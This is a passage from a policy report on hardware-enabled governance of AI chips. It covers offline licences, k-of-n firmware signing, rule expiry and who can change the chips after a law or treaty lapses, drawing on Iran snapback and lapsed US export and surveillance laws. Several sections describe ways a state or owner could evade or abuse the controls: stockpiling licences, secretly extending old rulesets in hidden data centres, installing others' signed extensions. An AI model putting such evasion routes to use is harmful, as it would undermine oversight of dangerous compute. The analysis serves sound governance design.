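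Disabling the control makes it much harder to bring back only if the process removes something that a later update can't restore, such as a secret key inside each chip or a tamper-proof enclosure. A final firmware version that merely leaves out the function might be legally sufficient but still easy to reverse.

The hardware ratchet is also weaker than Higgs's in one respect, because data centres replace their AI chips after some years, while courts can cite a precedent for a century. The old control disappears with the old chips unless the manufacturer carries it into the next design, which might well happen because removing a working feature also takes effort.

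### Keeping the control for emergencies

The same inequality can support the opposite conclusion. In the invented example, officials who had disabled the control did nothing about an emergency they rated at 70 points. If they were exaggerating the danger, the chips' owners avoided an unjustified use of the control. But if the danger was real, people suffered harm that an installed control could have prevented at a cost of 50 points. And if restoring the control requires new chips, more government spending won't help, because the emergency will be over before the chips arrive.

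Dalrymple (2025), in *flexHEG*, described a system that could respond in time. In a talk in February 2025, he proposed that the policies on a chip should be updatable perhaps every ten minutes, to allow an emergency response to an AI catastrophe. The secure processor could receive new rules by broadcast, even in a data centre whose network physically lets data in but not out. If investigators learned that a certain kind of training run was dangerous, chips around the world could be refusing such runs within half an hour. David Dalrymple was then a programme director at ARIA, the British research funder that commissioned the flexHEG reports, so his own agency was helping to develop the technology he described.

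Dalrymple attached conditions that answer some of the objections to built-in access. The owner should be able to trust that the chip will not help anyone read or alter the owner's data, whatever updates it later receives. The chip should restrict computations only under policies the authorities have disclosed, with no secret way to shut down one customer. Updates should also be able to permanently narrow the range of possible future policies, so that a government can credibly promise never to restrict certain things.

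That last condition allows a compromise between keeping the control in reserve and disabling it. Suppose a chip can enforce three types of rule: a location limit, a cap on the size of training runs, and a total shutdown. When the law lapses, the key holders could issue an update that permanently disables the location limit and the shutdown but keeps the cap available for an emergency. Owners would then have to worry about one dormant power instead of three.

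This condition is harder to implement than to state. Aarne and Petrie consider rules about future rules technically difficult, especially when the aim is as vague as preventing updates that disadvantage particular states. Giving up a whole type of rule, as in the example, should be easier to express in code than a ban on unfairness. Aarne and Petrie also discuss a simpler arrangement in which rules can only become more permissive, which could be achieved just by letting owners decline updates. But this would remove much of the value of keeping the control in reserve, because nobody could impose a new restriction in response to new evidence of danger, and owners could also refuse security fixes.

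Rapid activation would also make the keys harder to protect. Engineers normally protect a very valuable key by keeping it offline or splitting it among several people. Abelson and colleagues argued that police demands for rapid access would make both precautions impractical. A ten-minute update cycle allows 144 updates a day, and officials in several capitals probably could not take keys out of their safes that often. They could sign an emergency ruleset in advance and hold it back until needed, but then the signed file would itself be worth stealing. A reserve that takes a week to activate would be much easier to protect and still far quicker than making new chips.

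### What happens when an agreement collapses

The other argument for a reserve concerns what happens when a treaty ends. Aarne and Petrie warn that a verification-only agreement, where the chips report but don't restrict, leaves each state with a "compute overhang", a large amount of unrestricted computing power. The day after the agreement ends, a state that had been using its data centres to serve customers can start a previously forbidden training run. Its rivals know this and have reason to start first. The resulting race could be faster and more dangerous than if the states had gradually built up their data centres for such training.

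Aarne and Petrie nevertheless think that verification-only agreements would probably be more stable than agreements in which the chips enforce the rules. Their reasoning uses a simple model with two rival states. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each state, and winning an AI race is worth U. A race ends in catastrophe with probability p, and otherwise the state that broke the agreement first wins with probability q. Losing and catastrophe both count as zero. Breaking the agreement doesn't pay as long as

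U × (1 − p) × q < 1

With U at 1.5 and p at 0.1, a state gains by cheating only if its chance of winning exceeds about 74 percent. Verification should keep that chance close to one half, because the other side would soon notice and could respond with its own unrestricted chips. If the chips enforced the rules instead, a state that got around them could race ahead while its rivals' chips were still restricted. The overhang might also help deter cheating by making a race more dangerous. If p rises from 0.1 to 0.3, a cheater needs about a 95 percent chance of winning to gain.

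The model covers deliberate cheating, but an agreement can also end because its term runs out or a new government withdraws openly. The computing power is then no longer restricted, whatever the odds of winning. In those cases a dormant enforcement function might slow the race. Members could activate a temporary cap on training runs before the agreement ended and use the time to negotiate. But this would bring back the weakness that Aarne and Petrie see in enforcement, since a state that had secretly learned to defeat the cap would be the only one not bound by it. The states would also have to agree to activate the cap while failing to agree on much else.

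A more modest use of a reserve, restarting a suspended agreement, seems easier to defend. States that leave the verification equipment in the chips can resume the agreement by exchanging signed reports again, but if they have destroyed the equipment, they may have to wait years for new chips to replace the old ones.

Political interest can return much sooner than that. In September 2025 Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, told Transformer that location verification made sense only if Washington cared about restricting China's access to chips, a concern that "may not exist for much longer". Just over a year later, congressional leaders agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the defence package.

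### Snapback as a model

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran contained a legal reserve power of this kind. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the United Nations Security Council lifted its sanctions on Iran in Resolution 2231, which included a procedure, known as snapback, for restoring them. Any participating state could notify the Council that another was seriously failing to keep its commitments. The sanctions would then return after thirty days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so no country friendly to Iran could block the return. The power would expire in October 2025, ten years after the parties adopted the agreement.

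On 28 August 2025, Britain, France and Germany triggered the process for restoring UN sanctions on Iran. The Security Council failed to pass a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted, and they returned at the end of September, about three weeks before the power to restore them would have expired. The three governments didn't have to negotiate the sanctions again, because the old resolutions already contained them.

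A legislature that wanted to keep a chip control in reserve could specify in advance which event permits its use, who decides that the event has occurred, how long everyone has to object, and when the power ends for good. The key holders would have to issue an update on that end date that permanently removes the function. The law could also require them to load the date into the chips beforehand, so that removal wouldn't depend on anyone remembering or cooperating.

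Snapback also shows that states can disagree about who has the right to restore sanctions. The United States left the agreement in 2018 and tried to use the procedure in 2020. Most Council members replied that it had no right to do so because it was no longer a participant. In 2025, Iran, Russia and China disputed the European governments' right as well. States that reject a legal decision can refuse to carry it out, as Russia and China said they would, but a chip would execute any command with a valid signature. A mistaken or unlawful activation would therefore take effect immediately, before any dispute over who had the right to sign it.

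The deadline may also have encouraged the Europeans to act. They had offered to postpone it if Iran met certain conditions, but without an extension they had to use the power by October or lose it. An end date protects chip owners from a control that stays dormant forever, but it may make activation more likely in the last few months before it.

### Evidence that could change minds

Supporters of disablement should be more willing to accept a reserve if controls stayed dormant for long periods in hostile conditions, nobody misused them, and owners could verify this. A public test in which several governments kept their keys offline and still authorized an update within a few hours would address much of the worry about stolen keys. The case for a reserve would also be stronger if, in an emergency, officials needed to stop certain computations and could not do so by ordinary methods, such as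 ordering data-centre operators to cut the power. Without such a case, it is hard to say how much a control inside the chip would add.

Supporters of keeping the control in reserve should become less confident if intruders took over dormant controls, or if officials used them for purposes the original law never mentioned. Their case would also weaken if engineers showed in an exercise that they could restore a disabled control within weeks, because a government could then disable the control and still get it back in time. But the same result would trouble their opponents, because it would show that the control had not been disabled very thoroughly.

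## Who can still change the chip after the authority ends

Removing a control or bringing it back depends on who still holds the chip's signing keys. The day after the authority lapses, key holders can still add rules, relax them, or renew those about to expire. They can also refuse to sign, or stop issuing the operating licences that some chips need. Stopping takes no effort and can happen by accident, for example because the responsible office has closed.

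### The licence key and the firmware key

Offline licensing is the clearest example of why it matters which key somebody holds. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, took offline licensing from two earlier research groups and worked out a minimal version that a manufacturer could send to existing chips as a firmware update. He thought this might take less than a year, because Nvidia's public documents suggested that its H100 chip already had the necessary security features.

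In Petrie's design, the regulator signs each licence, which names one chip and gives it an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. When the chip starts up, it looks for an unused licence, checks the signature, and records the licence's number so that nobody can use it again. It then counts down the allowance, and when that runs out it needs another licence. Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 cycles, which would last just under six days at two billion cycles a second, a round figure for a modern AI chip.

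The regulator's public key is stored in the chip's firmware, which the manufacturer signs. The regulator can therefore issue or withhold licences but can't change the rules of the scheme. The manufacturer can't issue licences, but it can sign new firmware that accepts a different regulator's key or leaves out the licence check. If the law lapses and the regulator destroys its key, the manufacturer can still remove the check. If the manufacturer has gone out of business, the regulator's only option is to keep issuing licences for as long as anyone wants to use the chips.

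A single very large final licence would not solve this. The regulator could sign a licence for five years at the same speed, about 3.2 × 10^17 cycles, but in the minimal design a chip loses whatever is left of its licence when it is switched off and won't accept the same licence twice, so the licence would end at the first power cut. The regulator could instead leave each owner a stack of licences, but the chip may have to record used licences in one-way fuses, and Petrie guesses that tens or hundreds of these might be free. If each licence uses one fuse, a chip with 100 free fuses can start up at most 100 more times, however large the licences are. Foster's planned bill would need a duty to issue a final licence, and in this design that would have to be a duty to sign new firmware.

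Petrie treats the stockpiling of licences as an attack, since an owner with a stockpile could keep running its chips after the regulator withdrew approval. He suggests that regulators ask for attestation that a chip has used its old licences before they issue new ones. This is sensible while the law is in force, but after a lapse the most compliant owners would have the smallest reserves, and their chips would stop first.

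*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the first part of the flexHEG report, points out that the owner decides what information reaches the device and could block any command to stop. An off-switch therefore works reliably only if the chip stops when permission fails to arrive. This design makes the control hard to evade, but it also makes the chips depend on an issuer that may disappear. Geolocking has the same weakness, because whoever runs the landmark servers can shut down a geolocked chip by not answering it.

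How quickly the owner notices a lapse depends on how often the chip needs permission. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a stricter scheme, workload approval, in which the chip runs only computing jobs that a verifier has signed. The owner would lose the ability to start new kinds of jobs as soon as the verifier closed.

### Who might hold the keys

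The simplest arrangement leaves the firmware key with the manufacturer, as with most chips today. After a lapse, the manufacturer could still do everything listed at the start of this section, including stopping licences if it issues them. It could also remove the control faster than anyone else, because it needs no other signature. Petrie thinks manufacturers should deliver licences but not decide who gets them, since they have other interests, such as avoiding the bad publicity of a refusal. Those interests might help the owner after a lapse, because a manufacturer wants satisfied customers. But the manufacturer might also gain sales by leaving the control in place, since customers whose old chips stop working may have to buy new ones.

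A government that holds only the licence key can renew licences or refuse to renew them. If it also holds the firmware key, it has as much technical power over the chips as a manufacturer would. Its legal position is more awkward, because once its statute ends, an agency may have no legal power to sign anything, including a release it should have signed before then.

*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes that the people affected by an AI agent (a program that acts on its own) put up contributions for or against letting it run. If support is broad enough, the AI agent gets a signed licence with a computing budget and an end date. The paper treats whoever holds the licence key that the device trusts as the governance authority, so it considers the choice of holder a basic question of trust. Possible holders named in the paper include a regulator, a group of representatives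 who sign together, and an escrow agent, which is a neutral party who keeps something and hands it over under agreed conditions.

On that account, if the law lapses and the same people still hold the key, they keep the practical authority. This is mostly right, but in Petrie's design, whoever signs the firmware decides which licence key the device trusts, and can replace the supposed authority with a single update. A public vote over licences gives voters little security if a manufacturer can change the firmware without their consent.

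An escrow agent who holds the firmware key can do whatever the manufacturer could, so the owner just has to trust someone else instead. It would be safer to give the agent only a copy of the firmware that lacks the control and that the key holders have already signed. A dishonest agent could then free the chips too early but couldn't add rules. The key holders would have to keep replacing this file, because rollback protection stops a chip from installing older versions. A release signed in 2027 as version 8 would be useless in 2030 to a chip running version 12.

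No matter who holds the keys, chip owners may want proof that nobody has secretly signed other updates. Petrie and Aarne point out that it's easy to prove a key holder signed an update by showing the signature. Proving that the holder did not sign one would probably require hardware-backed evidence from every device that contains the key. A former regulator's promise that no hidden version exists is therefore hard to check.

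### How a flexHEG device accepts an update

FlexHEGs divide the power to sign among several parties. In k-of-n approval, n parties hold keys and any k of them can authorize an update. Petrie and Aarne's pseudocode for the check works like this:

1. The device computes a hash of the new firmware, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.
2. It goes through the signatures that came with the file and ignores any from a party that isn't on its list of authorized signers.
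3. It also ignores a second signature from a party it has already counted. Otherwise one party could sign k times.
4. It checks each remaining signature against that party's public key and the hash, and counts the party if the signature is valid.
5. It accepts the update as soon as the count reaches k. If the signatures run out first, it rejects the update.

Suppose A, B and C are the authorized signers and the device requires signatures from at least two of them (k = 2). If a file arrives with two signatures from A and one from an outsider, D, the device counts one valid signer and rejects the file. If B then adds a signature, the device accepts it.

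This check requires k signatures whether the new firmware is stricter or looser than the old, so a file that removes every rule needs as many as a file that adds one. Releasing a chip from the control also takes an update, so if the key holders can't agree to release it, the control stays in place after the law lapses.

If n parties each hold a key and a change needs k signatures, any n − k + 1 parties can block it. With five keys and k at 3, three parties can change the rules and three can block a change. If k rises to 5, any one party can block. Aarne and Petrie say that n − k votes are enough to block, which is one too few. Under 2-of-3 approval, a single refusal leaves two parties who can still sign. A high k therefore protects owners against new rules while the treaty is in force, but makes the old rules harder to remove afterwards.

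The same arithmetic applies to lost keys. Destroying the keys stops anyone from signing a new command, but it doesn't remove the rules already in the chips. If n − k + 1 keys are gone before the key holders sign a release, those rules stay for good, and if the rules expire, the chips may stop working altogether. The key holders should sign the release, wait until owners have installed it, and then destroy the keys.

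Petrie and Aarne allow the number of required signatures to depend on the change. A complete new version might need a large majority of signers, while a change to a number within a fixed range might need fewer. Dalrymple wanted the signers to be replaceable by update, with a "quorum to change the quorum", so that one government could start the scheme and others could join later without new hardware. After the legal authority lapses, the key holders could use the same feature to hand control of the chips to somebody else, such as a new treaty body or the chips' owners.

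For a treaty among major powers, Aarne and Petrie prefer a small set of approvers who must all sign any change to the chips' rules. A state without a veto would have reason to fear that the others might slow down a type of chip or AI model used mainly by that state, or threaten to do so to make it share its technology. Smaller states could form a bloc and hold one key together. Aarne and Petrie see a drawback, which is that new rules can be only as strict as the most risk-tolerant approver will accept. After the treaty ends, lifting the restrictions would also require every signature, so a single approver could keep them in place.

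### Rules with an expiry date

The update lifetime is meant to stop owners from ignoring new rules. Each ruleset contains a date, perhaps three months away, which the device checks against its own clock. If the owner hasn't installed a newer ruleset by then, the device locks down. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the earliest versions might last only a month, so that engineers could correct mistakes quickly, and that later ones could last longer.

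If the approvers can't agree on the next ruleset, every chip locks. An approver could therefore demand concessions by threatening to withhold its signature. Worse, an approver that had secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips could refuse to sign, which would disable everyone else's chips but not its own.

Aarne and Petrie therefore let some fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, extend the lifetime of the current ruleset. They also consider letting any single approver do it, but that approver could then cheat. Suppose all the approvers agree on a stricter ruleset because of a newly discovered danger. One of them could secretly extend the old ruleset and keep using it in a hidden data centre, where the chips could not detect that a newer one existed.

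Each remedy Aarne and Petrie discuss has a weakness. Requiring more signatures for an extension makes it easier for a few approvers to withhold theirs to pressure the rest, and with only three approvers, any two could pressure the third. Attestation would show which version a chip is running, but a state could claim that some of its chips had been lost in transit. The approvers' keys could also be kept in secure devices that number everything they sign and will not sign two conflicting versions, but Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

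After a lapse, extensions would be tempting because they need fewer signatures than a new ruleset, but they only prolong the old rules. Former treaty partners who couldn't agree on a release might still be extending the lapsed treaty's rules a year later to keep their data centres running.

Designers could also have the restrictions end automatically unless the owner renews them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes binding commitments, in which owners place their own chips under a ruleset for a fixed time, can't cancel early, and can have the commitment verified by others. When the time runs out, the owner is free without anybody's signature. Members of an agreement could promise to renew well before each commitment ended, so that a missed renewal would serve as a warning. If the agreement failed, a lot of computing power could become unrestricted at about the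 same time, but no chip would remain bound to rules that nobody had chosen to continue.

### Protections that key holders could not take away

A baseline ruleset would make the lockdown less strict. It might let a chip run any computation in a small cluster with a slow connection to the outside, or run particular AI models that an authority had already signed as safe. A company that mainly serves customers with approved models might be barely affected when its licence expired, but one that trains new models would have to stop training them.

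Aarne and Petrie also suggest that if most ordinary uses could continue, the approvers might not need a separate way to extend lifetimes. They think states might accept k-of-n approval without a veto, since a state that disliked a new ruleset could fall back on the baseline. But major states would probably still refuse an arrangement that could shut them out of frontier AI research indefinitely.

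They also consider the baseline very hard to build in early flexHEGs. The key holders couldn't force owners to replace it, so any mistake in it might be permanent. Its level is also hard to choose, because the rules above it have little effect if it allows too much, and the owner is hardly better off than after a lockdown if it allows too little. A model approved as safe could turn out to be dangerous years later.

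The rules about future rules that Dalrymple wanted could also protect owners, for example by forbidding any update that makes a chip report to the authorities. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* concludes that such rules are most likely not feasible, at least in early versions. Engineers would need a formal language for the rules, and exact definitions in that language of terms such as "backdoor" and "kill switch". The bottom layer of firmware could never be updated, so it would have to be correct from the start. Even if all this worked, there would be little guarantee that the people with power over the rules would agree to limit that power.

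These doubts are more credible because they come from the designers. They also mean an owner shouldn't count on a built-in promise that the control will stay within its original purpose. To keep it within that purpose, the first part of the flexHEG report recommends simpler chips that only verify, perhaps with binding commitments, and have no mechanism for forced updates.

Aarne and Petrie imagine using a one-way ratchet after a serious AI incident, so that the rules on new chips could only become more permissive. The chips would at first refuse every large computation, and the approvers would add exceptions as they learned which ones were safe. This might work well if the treaty lasts. But the ratchet only prevents tightening, and each exception still needs signatures, so the chips could be stuck at the strictest stage if the treaty collapsed in its first year.

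### When one of three states leaves

Suppose countries A, B and C each hold one key, every chip in the three countries trusts all three keys, and rules last three months. A then leaves the treaty. Its chips stay in its own data centres, so A decides which signed files to install, but it has found no way to bypass the hardware controls. There is no baseline ruleset, and the rules can be extended any number of times. Aarne and Petrie don't discuss this case, so the entries in the table are derived from the configurations they published.

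| Configuration (entries derived here from the published designs) | Can B and C put new rules on A's chips? | Who must sign to free A's chips? | Can B and C lock A's chips by refusing to sign? | What happens if nobody signs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three approve changes, any two can extend | No, A has a veto | A, B and C | Yes, if both refuse | Lockdown within three months |
| Any two approve changes and extensions | Yes, A must install them or let its chips lock | Any two | Yes, if both refuse | Lockdown within three months |
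| All three approve changes, any one can extend | No, A has a veto | A, B and C | No, A can extend the rules itself | Lockdown within three months |
| All three approve changes, no forced updates | No, A can veto or ignore them | A, B and C | No | The chips keep running under the old rules |

A cannot remove the restrictions on its chips by itself in any of these configurations. If any one state can extend the rules, A can keep its chips running for years, but they will still enforce a treaty that A has left. The same is true without forced updates, except that A doesn't have to sign the extensions. A is legally free again to train whatever models it likes, but its chips still block the training that the treaty prohibits.

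The last column is the worst for the owners. In three of the four configurations, all the chips, including those of B and C, become unusable within three months if nobody acts. This could happen if the whole treaty ended and each government closed the office that held its key, even if no government meant to punish anyone. The treaty limited only the largest training runs, but its end would stop every use of the chips, including weather forecasting.

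B and C would also find it hard to lock out A alone, because their own chips need an extension every three months. The published update check verifies the file and its signatures but not which chip is loading it. If extensions work the same way, A can install a copy of the one that B and C signed for themselves. To prevent this, B and C would have to keep the file secret in all their data centres or let their own chips lock too. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* makes the general point that a ruleset which is the same for everyone is hard to use against one party. Under 2-of-3 approval, however, B and C could sign a new version that runs only on listed chips. Operating licences would also solve the problem, since each can name a single device.

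Leaving the treaty doesn't remove A's key from the chips either. If all three states must approve changes, A can still veto new rules for B and C. Under 2-of-3 approval, B and C can remove A from the list of signers, but if they leave the threshold at two, either of them can then block any change.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, suggests that new AI chips could need continued approval from several parties. If a state withdrew, the others could disable its chips by no longer approving its licences. According to the commentary, no state, inside the treaty or out, should be able to create superintelligence, and disabling the chips may make stronger measures against the withdrawing state unnecessary. For someone who shares that premise, disabling the chips is a reasonable default when one state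 withdraws. It is harder to defend when the treaty ends for everyone, for example because the danger has passed.

The power to switch off another member's chips could also discourage states from joining. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues that governments will want a plausible way out because their view of AI's risks and benefits may change quickly, and that a treaty without one is more likely to be violated. He recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, partly because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. His proposal assumes that members can't switch off each other's chips. If they could, and rules lasted three months, at least one ruleset would expire during A's notice period. B and C could then refuse an extension and lock A's chips while A was still a member.

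The designers could prevent much of this by making the number of signatures required for a release depend on the date. Petrie and Aarne allow different kinds of update to require different signers and other conditions. The chips could require all three signatures for a release until the treaty's term ends in, say, 2032, and any one signature after that. Each state could then free its own chips on the first day after the treaty, even if the others no longer responded. This would not help if the treaty collapsed early, and it needs a clock that the owner can't move forward.

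### When a state needs its rival's signature

The most serious case for a government may be when it needs to remove the restrictions on its own chips quickly. Aarne and Petrie fear that a cheater could gain a lead under enforced rules. That lead grows until the other side has disabled the restrictions on its own hardware.

The three-state example shows where that delay comes from. Suppose A has found a flaw that frees its chips, and B and C learn that it has. If all three must approve changes, B and C need A's signature to release their own chips, and A has good reason to refuse. B and C could look for the same flaw, but they wouldn't know how long that would take. They could also try to break into the hardware, but in the strongest flexHEG design, trying to open the enclosure permanently disables the accelerator.

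B and C could also build new chips without the controls. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that a generation of chips remains useful for frontier development for 2.7 to 3.9 years after a newer one appears. If replacing restricted chips took about as long, B and C could be behind for years. They would also need access to chip factories and their suppliers, and Aarne and Petrie note that no single state has the whole supply chain for frontier chips.

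Under 2-of-3 approval, B and C could sign a release themselves. The delay would then be the time it takes to write, test and install one firmware version, and they could shorten it by preparing that version in advance. But A might never have joined on those terms, because B and C could also impose rules on it. Giving each state a veto would prevent that, but it would also let any one state keep the old rules in force for the others.

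With only two powers, as in Aarne and Petrie's model of an AI race, a release can require both signatures or just one. If it requires both, either power can keep the other's chips restricted by refusing to sign. If it requires one, either power can free its own chips at any time, so the control binds neither. Giving a third key to an escrow agent would add a middle option, in which the agent and the injured state could sign a release together. The agent would then have to judge, perhaps within days and on secret evidence, whether the other power had really cheated. It would also need a way to free only the injured state's chips, since a general release would free the cheater's remaining chips as well.

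## Whether the authority ends or moves to another law

Officials may still be entitled to use a control after the law behind it lapses, contrary to what this report has assumed so far. Another law may authorize its use, or the expired law may contain an exception that lets them continue. Location checks that an owner expects to end with the law could therefore remain lawful.

Export and surveillance laws have lapsed often enough to test whether the authority ends or moves to another law. The relevant facts in each case are what expired, what the law said about programmes already running, what the people running them did next, and how long the gap lasted.

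### Export controls that outlived their statute

Today's restrictions on AI chips belong to a set of regulations that the Commerce Department kept in force for almost seventeen years after their statute, the Export Administration Act of 1979, expired. The Act let the department require licences for "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. *Export Administration Act of 1979 Reauthorization* (Fergusson, Shuey and colleagues, 2003), a report by Congress's research service, put the control list at about 2,400 items and licence applications at 10,000 to 12,000 a year.

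Congress deliberately made the Act temporary. In 1977 a House committee had refused to make its predecessor permanent because it wanted to review such important legislation periodically. The committee also wrote that if renewal came late and the export law lapsed, the president could declare an emergency because of the lapse and keep the regulations in effect under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). Congress was then passing IEEPA, which lets a president regulate many foreign transactions after declaring a national emergency. Rogers (2003), in *Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control v. United States Department of Commerce*, counted six lapses of the 1979 Act, the shortest lasting five days. In each, the president did what the committee had described.

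One of the longest lapses in the Act began on 20 August 1994. The day before, President Clinton issued Executive Order 12924, which declared the Act's expiry itself "an unusual and extraordinary threat" to the country and told officials to continue applying its provisions. The department also published a major reorganisation of the regulations in March 1996, a year and a half after the statute expired.

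Congress revived the Act on 13 November 2000 and backdated the extension to cover the gap, but only until 20 August 2001. Three days earlier, President Bush signed Executive Order 13222, which again kept the regulations running under IEEPA. Presidents then extended the emergency by successive notices, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Decisions and Orders* records up to 2010. The arrangement lasted until 13 August 2018, when Congress repealed most of the 1979 Act, according to the U.S. Code's *Export Administration*. Over the 24 years from August 1994, the statute was in operation for about nine months.

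Congress tried to replace the expired law rather than do without export controls. In August 2001 one House committee added 35 amendments to its version of a replacement. The Senate passed its own version in September by 85 votes to 14, and another House committee amended the House version further in March 2002. The administration supported the Senate's bill and opposed the House's changes, and the legislation went no further, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Export Administration Act*. Legislators disagreed about how strict the controls should be, and the emergency order probably made it easier to go on disagreeing, because exporters still needed licences the day after the law expired.

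The law that finally replaced the Act, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, has no expiry date. Under its transition clause, regulations, orders and licences in effect on the day of enactment continued until someone changed them under the new Act. The definition of the export regulations, which *OFAC IEEPA ECRA* reproduces, expressly includes the version maintained under IEEPA. Judge Millett later wrote that the 2018 Act "legislatively confirmed" an authority that the department had long exercised. Commerce first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 by amending these regulations.

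IEEPA was not a perfect substitute, though. Fergusson and colleagues list what the government lost during the 1994 lapse:

- Penalties fell. A company that deliberately broke the rules risked a fine of $50,000, compared with $1 million or five times the value of the exports under the 1979 Act.
- Enforcement agents lost their police powers and had to become special deputy US marshals to get them back.
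- IEEPA had no explicit clause to keep companies' licence applications confidential.
- The president could not use it to extend the 1979 Act's limits on judicial review.

The duty to obtain a licence therefore survived almost intact, while the provisions around it became weaker or uncertain. Most of the litigation was about those provisions.

### What the courts decided

The question of appeals arose in the case of Micei International, a Macedonian supplier of sporting and military goods. In 2008 Commerce accused it of breaking the export regulations in transactions in 2003, two years after the 1979 Act had expired. The department fined the company $126,000 and suspended its export privileges for five years. It also told the company it could appeal directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, as the Act had provided.

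In *Micei International v. Department of Commerce*, Griffith (2010) wrote for the D.C. Circuit that it had no power to hear the case. The provision giving it jurisdiction had expired, and the president could not restore it by executive order because only Congress can give such a court jurisdiction. This didn't free Micei from the fine, which it could still challenge in a lower court. Griffith added that IEEPA "might very well permit" a president to maintain many of the export rules themselves, and he cited decisions from 1987 and 2001 that accepted IEEPA as the basis for enforcing them.

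The decision also explains a savings clause, which keeps part of a law in force after the rest has ended. The United States has a general savings clause for all federal statutes, which lets officials punish violations committed while a temporary law was in force, unless that law provides otherwise. The clause did not apply to Micei's transactions because they took place in 2003, after the 1979 Act had ended. If Micei had broken the rules in July 2001, the Act would still have governed its case.

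The legal dispute over confidentiality was closer. In July 1999 the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, a research group, asked for records of licence applications for exports to China, India, Israel, Pakistan and Russia since 1995. The Freedom of Information Act lets the government withhold records that another statute exempts from disclosure. The 1979 Act contained such an exemption, but the Act was not in force when the companies applied or when the group asked for the records.

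Two of the three judges sided with the government. Judge Rogers reasoned that Congress had consistently wanted these records kept confidential and had known that presidents would fill the gaps between renewals. Judge Randolph dissented, summing up the majority's position as "The statute has expired but its legislative history is good law." He argued that an executive order is not a statute and that IEEPA doesn't mention the export law.

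Randolph has the stronger argument about the text, but the majority's approach may be the better guide to what courts will do when Congress has treated a lapse as routine for decades. Some exporters were on the winning side, as an industry coalition supported the government because the records contained its members' business information.

In 2013, a federal judge in California held that neither the expired Act, IEEPA nor the executive order allowed Commerce to withhold licence records from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), according to the Department of Justice's *Elec. Frontier Found. v. Dep't of Commerce* (2013). The government appealed. In its brief, EFF (2014) argued that the case differed from earlier ones, in which Congress had eventually renewed the law, because Congress had not acted for more than ten years.

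While the appeal was pending, Congress passed a law concerning the old confidentiality clause. Koppel (2015), a government lawyer, told the appeals court that the president had signed it on 18 December 2014. The Ninth Circuit (2015) set the 2013 ruling aside and sent the case back. Blutstein (2015) writes in *Court opinion issued Nov. 6, 2015* that the new law appeared to revive the expired Act retroactively. A chip owner who won a case about a lapsed tracking law could face the same problem, because the legislature might close the gap with a retroactive law after the judgment.

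### Surveillance laws with exceptions for work in progress

Surveillance officials have sometimes been able to rely on an expired statute, whereas export officials had to find a second one. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies compel phone and internet companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. Congress let it lapse at the end of 12 June 2026, the first missed deadline since the programme began in 2008.

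Each year a special court approves the programme through a document called a certification. Shutt's *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves on national* reports that if the statute lapses, collection may continue until the current certification ends, in this case in March 2027. The law therefore allowed up to nine more months of collection. KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) adds that companies still had to comply and risked fines of $250,000 a day if they refused.

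Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Judiciary Committee, said that continued collection was "not a certainty" and predicted lawsuits that might interrupt it. According to *FISA* (Grayer, Kim and DeChalus, 2026), phone carriers had warned that Congress could not expect them to bear the legal liability after the expiry. But Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, a critic of the programme, told KIOS that the companies' duty was clear and that the special court had thirty days to resolve any challenge.

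An American Civil Liberties Union lawyer agreed with Goitein, and Glenn Gerstell, a former chief lawyer of the National Security Agency, said the lapse was not "a horrific risk", though he thought it was irresponsible of Congress to accept any risk. Their reading of the law is probably right, since critics and a former insider understood it in much the same way. But they all spoke around the day of the lapse, so their statements can't show whether every company kept complying that summer.

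The agencies also kept other powers. Homeland Security News Wire's *FISA Section 702 Lapsed on Friday* (2026), an opinion article opposing renewal without a warrant requirement, notes that the Act's original provisions on wiretaps and physical searches do not expire. Under those provisions, officials must justify each target to the court. This is slower and requires more evidence, so the agencies could not simply have moved the whole programme to them.

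Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the FBI obtain court orders for business records and other "tangible things" relevant to a national security investigation. It expired on 15 March 2020, but the expiry clause let the FBI keep using it for investigations that had begun before that date and for offences that had begun or occurred by then. For new matters, the FBI was left with a much narrower provision from 1998, which covers only carriers, hotels, storage facilities and vehicle rental companies.

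The House and Senate each passed a renewal in 2020 but never agreed on a common text, and the 2024 law that renewed Section 702 did not restore the broader power. The gap therefore lasted at least four years for new investigations. There may have been no gap for investigations that began before the lapse, because an investigation of a terrorist group or a foreign intelligence service can remain open for many years, and the FBI can keep asking for records in it.

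A chip law could contain either kind of exception. Suppose Commerce approves tracking programmes one year at a time and the statute lapses in June. With an exception like Section 702's, tracking could continue until the current approval ends, perhaps the following March, and every owner could know the date. With one like Section 215's, Commerce could keep locating chips in any smuggling investigation it had already opened. Owners might not know that an investigation existed or when it would close.

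### A directive that a court struck down

When a court annuls a law, there may be no exception that lets existing programmes continue. On 8 April 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union declared the Data Retention Directive invalid because it interfered with privacy more than was strictly necessary. The directive, adopted in 2006, had required EU countries to make telecoms companies keep records of who contacted whom, when and from where, for six months to two years. An adviser to the court had suggested keeping the directive in effect while legislators repaired it, but the judges allowed no such period.

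But the national laws remained, because striking down an EU directive doesn't repeal the laws that national parliaments passed to carry it out. A directive from 2002 also still allowed countries to require data retention under certain conditions. Governments could therefore argue that it permitted the laws that the later directive had obliged them to pass.

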